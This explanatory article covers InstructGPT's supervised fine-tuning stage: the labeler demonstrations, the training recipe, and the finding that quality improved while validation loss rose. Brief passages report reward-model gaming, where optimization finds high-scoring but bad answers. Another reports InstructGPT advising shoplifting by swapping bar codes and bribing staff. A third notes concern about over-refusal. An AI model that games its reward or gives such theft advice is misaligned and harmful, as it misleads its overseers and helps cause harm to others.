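# The supervised fine-tuning stage of InstructGPT and its human-written demonstrations

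## GPT-3 and the three training steps of InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. OpenAI started with GPT-3, its general text-prediction model from 2020, and trained it further with the help of about 40 contractors, called labelers. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which are answers that labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The two later stages used the labelers' rankings of answers written by models.

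OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* on 27 January 2022 and made them the default on its API, the service through which outside developers send text to its models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave the technical account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which they posted on 4 March 2022 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to the announcement, the API models were trained on the same human data as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method. An earlier version, trained only on demonstrations, had been on the API since January 2021.

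InstructGPT comes in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), usually shortened to 1.3B, 6B and 175B. All three have GPT-3's architecture, so any difference in behavior between GPT-3 and an InstructGPT model of the same size comes from the extra training.

### How GPT-3 continues a prompt

GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

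$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

During pretraining, its original training stage, GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, mostly text from the internet. At each position, the training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, useful, or does what a reader asked for.

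In two of the published samples, the 175B GPT-3 continued the prompt instead of answering it. In the first, a labeler defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request for a sentence. The labeler's own answer was a single sentence about a lucky chance meeting, beginning "Running into Margaret". GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one vocabulary exercise may well contain several. The second prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more story assignments about other characters.

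Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the point, though they did not select among the outputs, and they did not adapt the prompts to GPT-3. People who used GPT-3 regularly had learned to write prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. They often used few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of the task before the case to be answered. To get a sentence corrected, for example, a user would type a faulty sentence and its correction, then a second faulty sentence, and leave the second correction blank. GPT-3 could therefore often do the task, but it did not reliably treat an instruction as something to carry out.

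### Demonstrations, rankings, reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by changing the training text. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by a labeler's answer. After the serendipity prompt, training raises the probability of "Running", then of "into" given "Running", and so on to the end of the sentence. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model is likely to continue a request by carrying it out.

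An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. With only about 13,000 examples, an epoch is short, and further passes risk making the model memorize particular answers. To detect this, developers set some demonstrations aside and measure the model's loss on them, again as average negative log probability per token. If this validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, and the standard response is to stop training.

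In the second step the labelers judged answers instead of writing them. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model (RM) to predict the rankings. A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single number, a score for the answer, in place of next-token probabilities. Training breaks each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and for each pair minimizes

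$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between two scores matters. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer, a lead of two points to 88%. One 6B reward model served for all three sizes of InstructGPT.

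The third step needs no new human judgments. The model receives a prompt that an OpenAI customer typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds over about 31,000 different prompts. "PPO" is also the paper's name for the resulting models. Their training starts from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. This starting model is separate from the SFT model in the human ratings and was trained more briefly.

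A reward model is a rough stand-in for the people behind it. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose rankings had played no part in training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. An algorithm that does nothing but chase the score will sooner or later find answers that score well and read badly. PPO therefore works with a reduced reward:

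$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{PPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the PPO model gives its answer the same probability as the supervised model, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the answer keeps its full score. If the PPO model makes the answer a million times more probable, the logarithm is 13.8, and at OpenAI's setting of $\beta=0.02$ the deduction is about 0.28 points. A long answer can reach a ratio that large because its ratio is the product of the ratios for its hundreds of tokens.

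Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are still meaningful. When they weakened the penalty, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. OpenAI's post about the work includes an example produced with a much weaker penalty. It summarizes a message from a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, and it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

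PPO also made the models worse at some standard academic tests, despite the KL penalty. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175B GPT-3 scored 69.8 out of 100 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, while the SFT model scored 65.9 and the PPO model 52.0. Ouyang and colleagues tried a penalty a hundred times stronger on the 1.3B model, but the declines remained. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. This variant, called PPO-ptx, combines each PPO update with next-token prediction training on samples of GPT-3's original training data. It brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some other tests, including translation from French. In the paper, "InstructGPT" without qualification refers to the PPO-ptx models.

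### Where the recipe came from

Little of this was new in 2022. Learning from human comparisons began with Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the method's move to language models to 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's in more than 85% of comparisons.

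Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices the models had mostly learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that only 29% of the sentences in the model's summaries of Reddit posts, and 2.5% of those in its news summaries, were not copied word for word from the source. The instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. The labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people, but the researchers did not. A reward model learns the habits of the people who train it, including their shortcuts, and in later projects OpenAI put much more effort into instructing labelers and checking their work.

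Ziegler and colleagues did not use labeler-written demonstrations in their main method, and they trained their summarization models with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, using Reddit posts whose authors had written their own short summaries. They measured the KL penalty from the supervised model, as InstructGPT later did. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3B model, after reinforcement learning, to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

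OpenAI's team also explained why imitation should fall short. The training loss does not distinguish between a grave error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It also rewards the model for reproducing bad summaries along with good ones. Both points are fair, but the experiment is weaker evidence against demonstrations than it looks, because the supervised models learned from summaries by Reddit users, which varied in quality. The team acknowledged that it had not tried spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations and training on those, because of the cost.

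The closest precedent for InstructGPT's first step is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and others at OpenAI. In that work, labelers wrote summaries, the model learned to imitate them, and rounds of reward modeling and reinforcement learning followed. InstructGPT kept that order but widened the task from summaries to almost anything a customer might type, including stories, advertisements, brainstorming, rewriting, questions and chat. Unlike the Reddit posts used in earlier summarization work, which came with summaries, customers' prompts had no answers attached, so people had to write them.

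Lambert treats the three steps as the standard recipe of the period around ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Developers have since added many stages, and the supervised data has changed. For example, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other models. But a supervised stage still normally comes before reinforcement learning.

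### The compute bill

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the demonstrations took very little computation compared with pretraining. Training computation is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for 24 hours, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining the 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists as $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the 175B SFT model, about 0.13% of the pretraining figure, and 60 for the 175B PPO-ptx model, about 1.6%. The pretraining text used in PPO-ptx accounts for part of the difference between the two models, since it alone doubled the training time. These figures don't include the labelers' hours.

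OpenAI argued that training with under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining can teach a model little that is new, so the procedure is better seen as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The few-shot prompts support this view, since they brought out some of the same abilities without any training. But the small amount of training doesn't prove it, because even a short course of training could in principle add a skill. Lambert holds a version of this view but expects it to stay correct only for light additional training, not for the newest models, whose developers do far more reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's training was very light by that standard, and its supervised stage was even lighter.

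## Collecting the demonstrations: prompts, labelers and instructions

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 on instructions, but its customers rarely sent any and instead typed text for GPT-3 to continue. In an invented but typical example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone looking for a boy's name might list "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and leave the model to fill in the third line. GPT-3 would have learned little about instructions from such prompts, so OpenAI asked its labelers to write the first prompts as well as answer them.

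### Where the prompts came from

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. A plain prompt could be any task the labeler thought up, as long as the tasks were varied overall. A few-shot prompt contained an instruction with several queries and their answers. A user-based prompt was based on a use that someone had described when applying for API access. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeler first read a list of them and wrote general tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant.

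OpenAI used this material to train a model only on demonstrations, and put it on the API in January 2021. Customers who tried the model in the Playground now had a reason to type instructions, so OpenAI could start collecting real instructions from them. The paper gives fictional but realistic examples, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, and not from customers' own products that used the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. Each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them in a pop-up that it might train future models on their prompts. It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with long shared openings, and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. It also split the data so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. The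 accounts of how OpenAI handled personal data differ slightly. Ouyang and colleagues write that they filtered out training prompts containing personal information, while OpenAI wrote in its announcement that human annotators removed the information from the prompts.

These rules also affected whose requests the model learned from. People typed Playground prompts by hand, and these may differ from the prompts that finished products send. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the customer base toward the company's own networks.

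### How many answers people wrote

Labelers wrote 89% of the 12,725 prompts in the training set for the supervised stage. The lengths below are in tokens and cover the training and validation data combined.

| | Labeler prompts | Customer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Validation examples | 1,550 | 103 |
| Median prompt length | 324 | 67 |
| Median answer length | 18 | 39 |
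| Mean answer length | 38 | 88 |

The later stages relied much more on customers, who supplied 80% of the training prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. The customer prompts in the supervised set came from roughly 870 customers, who averaged 1.65 prompts each, so the 200-prompt cap can have affected very few of them.

The count of 11,295 labeler prompts is higher than the number labelers wrote separately, because OpenAI made several training examples from each few-shot prompt. For example, a labeler might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and five tweets, each with the answer "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI could turn this into five training examples. The first would contain the instruction, tweets two to five with their answers, and then tweet one, whose answer the model must predict. In the second, the model must predict the answer to tweet two, and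 so on. In general, $K$ query-answer pairs give $K$ examples, each with the other $K-1$ pairs as context.

In this scheme every example still has its own target answer, but the five targets belong to a single task and are one word long. If all the labeler prompts had come from sets of five, they would contain only 2,259 different instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure more loosely, as sampling different sets of worked examples for the same instruction, which could make one answer the target several times. With two worked examples per prompt instead of four, the same five tweets would yield up to 30 training examples, since there are six ways to choose the two worked examples for each target tweet. The paper does not report how many prompts were few-shot, how large $K$ usually was, or how many answers the labelers wrote independently. The often-quoted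 figure of 13,000 demonstrations therefore counts training examples, and the number of separately written answers could be well below it.

The lengths in the table are consistent with a large share of few-shot prompts. Labeler prompts are long, as they would be if many contained worked examples, and their answers are short, with a quarter having nine tokens or fewer. Multiplying the mean lengths by the counts gives about 488,000 tokens of answers to labeler prompts and 135,000 tokens of answers to customer prompts. The total, including the validation data, is about 620,000 tokens, or one for every 480,000 that GPT-3 processed in pretraining. Customer prompts account for 11% of the examples, but their answers make up 22% of the answer text.

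Even these figures are a little uncertain, for two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues report prompts as long as 2,048 tokens but also write that they filtered out prompts longer than about 1,000, so either they counted before filtering or they applied the filter to only some of the training. They also write that they split the training and validation data by customer, but this applies to only 103 of the 1,653 validation prompts, and they do not explain how they split the labelers' prompts. If examples built from one instruction ended up in both sets, the validation set would be an easier test than it looks.

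The paper's best-known breakdown of uses covers the customer prompts used for the reward model rather than the demonstrations. Of those prompts, 45.6% were for generation (stories, emails, advertisements), 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were for brainstorming. The supervised set has only partial annotations. Labelers marked 27% of its training prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 19% of the reward model's. They marked 0.9% as sensitive, compared with 6.9%. The supervised model was thus trained on a different mix of tasks from the one on which people later rated it. A language classifier identified 96% of all the project's data as English, and OpenAI thought the true figure might be 99% or more.

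### The labelers

OpenAI found its roughly 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It chose them with a screening test that focused on sensitive material. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own. Candidates also answered a small set of delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to assemble a team with broad coverage.

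The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They were soft, and the final choice of labelers was subjective. Only the writing test directly measured the skill needed for the supervised stage, and it used a kind of prompt that makes up about 1% of the training set. Ouyang and colleagues mention no test of whether candidates could accurately summarize an article or explain a scientific idea.

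Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Most seemed content with the work. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, though six found the task repetitive. But fewer than half the team replied, and people who disliked the job may have been less likely to answer a survey about it.

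OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with full-time labelers. New labelers went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. As a result, the demonstrations reflect the researchers' judgment as well as the labelers', particularly on borderline cases that labelers asked about. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point and call for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

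### The labeling instructions

A labeler who received a prompt had to work out what its author wanted. Often the prompt stated the task directly. Sometimes the author only implied it, for example by giving two stories about frogs and expecting a third, or by writing only the opening of a story. OpenAI asked labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Labelers saw only the text and did not know who had written it or what the answer was for, so their demonstrations reflect their guesses about the request. They marked about 5% of the supervised training prompts as ambiguous.

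Labelers also had to consider wishes the user had left unstated, above all that the answer be true and not harmful. These aims can conflict with doing what the user asked. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The instructions printed in the paper are the later ones, which makes this change easy to miss. They come from the guide for the final evaluations and explain how to rate finished outputs. Under them, for instance, an answer to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise. The paper does not include the guide that labelers followed when writing demonstrations, and OpenAI revised its instructions repeatedly during the project. The few points above are all that is known about the writing instructions.

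OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over demonstrating refusals because the researchers thought the right amount of caution depended on the application and were concerned that a model trained on refusals might turn down innocent requests. They left the question of refusals for later work. In one published sample, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the finished 175B InstructGPT suggests switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the priority on helpfulness in the training data, but the sample comes from the model after reinforcement learning, so the rankings may have contributed as much as the demonstrations.

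### Three published demonstrations

The paper includes five demonstrations, all written for labeler-written prompts. The researchers picked them from a group of 15 to show a range of tasks. The sentence about serendipity is one of them. Another is for a prompt containing a September 2020 news report on the American job market and a request for one positive and one negative trend, as bullet points with a capital letter and a period. The labeler gave the fall in the jobless rate from 15% in April to 8.4% in August as the positive trend, and for the negative one wrote that jobless claims had risen "from 860,000 to 870,000".

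The format is right and both trends are in the report. But the earlier number of claims was 866,000, so the increase was 4,000, not 10,000 as in the labeler's version. The training loss doesn't treat factual errors differently, so the model learns the wrong figure along with the correct 8.4%.

Even so, this answer is better than the ones the models gave. GPT-3 continued the news story and invented a quotation from an economist. InstructGPT produced two bullet points, but the first described recent job gains as greater than in earlier months, when the report had described them as slowing.

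The weakest of the five demonstrations answers a question about the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress. The prompt begins with ELI5, internet shorthand for "explain like I'm five", but the labeler's answer mentions the glottis, the vagus nerve, adrenaline and cortisol, which are too technical for a five-year-old. The labeler also writes that the vagus nerve signals the organs to pump blood faster, but the vagus nerve slows the heart, and the sympathetic nervous system speeds it up. This mistake is harder to catch than the one about jobless claims because nothing in the prompt contradicts it, so a reviewer would have had to know some physiology or look it up.

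For a third prompt, the labeler had to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list. The demonstration lists all nine ingredients on one line and adds nothing. It begins with "ucchini", though the missing letter may be a typesetting error. InstructGPT's list is tidier and looks more useful, but it includes quantities that aren't in the recipe, eight zucchini and a pound of beef. The demonstration is the better example because a shopper might rely on the invented amounts.

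Five examples, chosen for variety, are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that factual mistakes got into the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe any step in which a second person checked them.

### Human-written and model-written answers

In 2021 OpenAI had little choice but to have people write the answers, because its strongest general model, GPT-3, was the one it was trying to improve. Lambert dates the shift to model-written training data to the arrival of GPT-4 and its equivalents, and considers earlier models, including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, too unreliable for producing such data. Small human-written datasets remained competitive for some time after ChatGPT's launch. No Robots, among the best available, had about 10,000 examples, fewer than OpenAI's 2022 dataset.

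That period was short. Lambert thinks models overtook people at writing answers within a year or two, and that model-written data has now "largely won" for supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have also grown. OpenAI's supervised dataset has about 6.5 million tokens, including prompts, while Tülu 3's has around 500 million and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of model-written reasoning, has around 10 billion.

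Many developers now mix human-written and model-written examples. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) calls the first kind "organic" and the second "synthetic", and notes that people can correct synthetic answers and models can improve organic ones. For the language model in *Grove MoE* (2025), the developers started with one to two million examples from human annotations and open-source material. They then had models write new prompts and several candidate answers to each, and had another model grade the answers against a detailed rubric. They say they did this because human-written data is scarce and expensive, which does not show which kind of answer trains a model better.

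*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using solutions from different sources. The model scored 44.2% with the dataset's own solutions, 62.0% with solutions by GPT-4 and 58.2% with solutions by Claude. But on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a scene continues, training on the correct labels alone gave 77.2%, against 65.9% with answers by GPT-4. Model-written answers may help most where the answer has to spell out its steps. Half of OpenAI's answers to labeler prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for steps.

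Evidence on general instruction-following is thinner. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two released versions of a model, one tuned on human-produced data and the other partly on data from ChatGPT. The human-data version did worse on certain benchmarks, but its training data included older academic datasets converted with templates, so the result is a poor guide to how purpose-written demonstrations would have done. None of these experiments compares a model trained on careful human writers' responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or advertisements, with one trained on a strong model's responses to the same prompts.

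According to *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), model-written answers mix the ability to follow instructions with facts that the writing model picked up in pretraining, and a model trained on them has to absorb both. The paper reports that answers generated with a method designed to suppress the pretrained knowledge made better training data. Human answers can have the same problem. For example, the labeler who explained the anxiety lump showed GPT-3 how to respond to a question but also taught it some mistaken physiology.

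People have kept a clearer advantage in writing prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired instructions that people had typed to chatbots with answers from a model, and compared this data with fully synthetic sets of the same size. With 200,000 examples per set and the same model writing all the answers, training on the human instructions gave a score of 6.50 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 5.82 for the synthetic ones. With about 49,000 examples, the scores were 6.20 and 5.61. Only the instructions differed, so they must account for the gap. This suggests that the customer prompts OpenAI collected were worth the effort, but they supplied only 1,430 of the 12,725 examples in its supervised training set.

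## Training on the demonstrations and passing the model on

OpenAI trained two sets of models on the 12,725 examples. The SFT baseline went through the data 16 times, and people later rated its answers against those of the PPO models. The PPO starting model went through the data only twice before reinforcement learning began. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes PPO in its introduction as further training of the SFT baseline, but its appendix describes a separate starting model.

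| | SFT baseline | PPO starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | none reported | 10% |
| Initial or peak learning rate, 1.3B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Initial or peak learning rate, 6B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Initial or peak learning rate, 175B | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size, 1.3B and 6B | 32 | 32 |
| Batch size, 175B | 8 | 8 |
| Basis for the final choice | reward-model score | low validation losses |

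### The loss and the training recipe

The standard loss for this kind of training is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the labeler's answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $N$ the total number of answer tokens and $\theta$ the model's parameters. This version counts only the answers. Ouyang and colleagues do not write out their loss or mention whether they also trained on the prompts. That could matter, because the dataset has more than nine times as much prompt text as answer text, and a loss computed over everything would mostly reflect how well the model predicts prompts.

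The batch size is the number of examples used in each parameter update. With batches of 32, one epoch takes about 400 updates and all 16 epochs take about 6,400. The 175B model uses batches of 8, so it takes about 1,600 updates per epoch and 25,400 in all.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. OpenAI started at the full rate, with no warm-up period, and lowered it to 10% of that value along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first and levels off toward the end. OpenAI also used residual dropout of 0.2. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running set of numbers that the next layer reads, and dropout sets a random fifth of that output to zero at each training step. This makes memorization harder because any particular internal feature may be missing at a given step.

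OpenAI tried learning rates spaced by a constant ratio, seven for each of the two smaller models and five for the 175B model. It searched for the number of epochs in the same way. Sixteen epochs was therefore the best of a few widely spaced values, and 12 or 20 might have worked just as well.

### Rising validation loss, better answers

Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT models overfit on validation loss after one epoch, which would usually be a reason to stop training. But with more epochs, the models' answers got higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people. The paper has no curve of loss or ratings by epoch, so the size of both effects is unknown.

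Ouyang and colleagues cite OpenAI's earlier work on book summaries for a similar result. But *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports training its supervised models for a single epoch and describes no runs beyond that for comparison, so it provides weak evidence of overfitting and no evidence that further training helps.

Validation loss can rise while human ratings improve, because the loss depends on how probable the model finds the labeler's exact words, while raters judge the answer the model writes. Suppose a held-out prompt asks for one tip for a job interview, and the labeler's answer begins with "Arrive". After one epoch, the model might give "Arrive" a probability of 0.2 and "Research" 0.4, with the other 0.4 spread over unhelpful openings. After 16 epochs, it might give "Arrive" 0.05, "Research" 0.9 and everything else 0.05. The loss on the labeler's word has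 risen from 1.61 to 3.00, but the chance of a useful opening has also risen, from 60% to 95%. A person reading "Research the company beforehand" has no reason to rate it lower because the labeler gave a different tip.

Validation loss is also measured under easier conditions than ordinary use. The model predicts each token from the labeler's preceding words, but when it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own. If each token has a 1% risk of sending the answer off course, only 37% of 100-token answers stay on course. At a risk of 0.1%, 90% do. A model that has become more decisive may stay on course more often, even if its word choices often differ from the labeler's.

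These explanations came after the fact. OpenAI measured the overfitting and the better ratings but did not publish a test of why they occurred together.

In related OpenAI work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by a 6.7B supervised model and checked how often labelers preferred the one to which the model gave the higher probability. They did so 54.3% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Labelers preferred the longer summary 56.9% of the time, and their choices matched the 6.7B reward model's 69.7% of the time. The experiment did not vary the length of training, but it suggests that a supervised model's probabilities are a poor guide to which of its answers people will like.

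OpenAI did use validation loss to decide when to stop training the reward model. It stopped after one epoch because further passes quickly made the loss worse. This loss measures how well the model predicts labelers' preferences, which is what the reward model is trained to do.

### Choosing a version by its reward-model score

OpenAI chose the final SFT models by the reward model's scores on the validation set. Ouyang and colleagues had found that these scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

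The SFT baseline was trained only on demonstrations, but labelers' rankings helped decide which trained version became the baseline. A developer with the same demonstrations and no rankings would have needed another way to choose, and choosing by validation loss would have given them a worse model. Using the rankings therefore made the baseline harder for the PPO models to beat.

OpenAI used the same score to pick its other baselines. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, and kept the highest-scoring model from each. For the few-shot baseline, two researchers each spent an hour writing text to put in front of the user's prompt, and OpenAI kept the text that gave GPT-3 the highest score.

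OpenAI chose the final PPO models differently, picking the versions that people had rated highest on a scale from 1 to 7. This made sense because PPO trains a model to raise its reward-model score, which makes that score less trustworthy. However, OpenAI selected the SFT baseline only on a prediction of human judgment, so the PPO models may have had a small advantage in the later ratings.

### Later experiments with long fine-tuning

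Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found the same gap between loss and quality. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned Meta's 65B LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with a form of dropout borrowed from InstructGPT. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, did not correlate with the quality of the answers, so they used 50 held-out prompts to pick a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs.

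*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) gives the numbers that are missing for InstructGPT. It describes a 7B Mistral model trained for 15 epochs on about 4,000 examples and evaluated after each epoch on 100 held-out examples. The held-out loss was lowest at epoch 2, but the win rate, adjusted for answer length, was highest at epoch 11. This is close to OpenAI's experience, though both results come from a single training run.

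#### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a more extreme experiment in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained several models for 20 epochs on just 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was near zero, which they called "hyperfitting". The models then continued passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text, always choosing the most probable next token, and freelancers compared each continuation with the original author's. For the 8B Llama 3.1 model, hyperfitting raised the share of longer continuations judged at least as good as the original from 25.6% to 42.9%. Its perplexity on the same texts rose from 13.1 to 103, equivalent to an increase in loss from 2.57 to 4.63.

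Carlsson and colleagues traced the high loss to overconfidence. Hyperfitting raised the average probability that the 8B model gave its top token from 48% to 74%. In one example, the model gave "Manchester" almost no chance of coming next. Once the text had supplied that word, the model gave "United" a probability of 93%, but the next word was "City". Each such miss adds heavily to the loss, even though "Manchester United" would have read naturally.

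To the extent that longer training sharpened the model's predictions, OpenAI could have had the same benefit by sampling from the one-epoch model at a lower temperature. Temperature controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens, and a value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In OpenAI's book project, labelers gave the best ratings to the 6B supervised model at about 0.6 and to the 175B model at about 0.3, which suggests that a lower temperature would have helped. But temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, and Carlsson and colleagues' models improved even though they always chose that token. Longer training must therefore have changed some of their top choices. Why the new choices were better is an open question, and training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the top choices.

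The result applies only loosely to InstructGPT. Models that always take the top token tend to repeat themselves, and hyperfitting largely stopped this. Compared with the original 8B model using ordinary random sampling, the gain was much smaller, from 38.5% to 42.9% on longer texts and none on shorter ones. The models also continued passages rather than carrying out instructions.

#### Perplexity and repeated data

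In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models and concluded that low perplexity is a strong predictor of successful fine-tuning. They measured the perplexity of the training data under the base model, before any fine-tuning, and found that models gain more from text to which they already assign fairly high probability. That finding is compatible with a fine-tuned model getting better while its loss on held-out answers gets worse.

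Harada and colleagues' results conflict with LIMA on the value of hand-picked examples. In their tests, LIMA's examples brought no substantial gains over equally small samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets. But they agree that a small dataset can be enough, since models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over models trained on 1,000.

The strongest recent support for repeating data comes from training on long written-out reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares runs with the same number of updates and finds that more epochs on a smaller dataset substantially outperform fewer epochs on a larger one. This held for all the models, benchmarks and data sources in the study. The paper suggests using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop, but it doesn't explain why repetition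 helps or give a rule for choosing the dataset's size in advance.

Over 16 epochs, OpenAI showed the model about 204,000 examples, counting repeats. The 2026 result makes it less certain that one pass over 204,000 different demonstrations would have been better, or that OpenAI repeated its data only because it could not afford more. But that result concerns reasoning, while most InstructGPT prompts asked for things like stories and advertisements, and nobody seems to have run the comparison for those.

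### What PPO took from the supervised stage

OpenAI started reinforcement learning (PPO) from a separately fine-tuned model rather than from its best-scoring SFT model. It made this model by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. For each model size, it tried several learning rates and chose one with low validation losses on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text, although it had not relied on validation loss to choose the SFT baseline.

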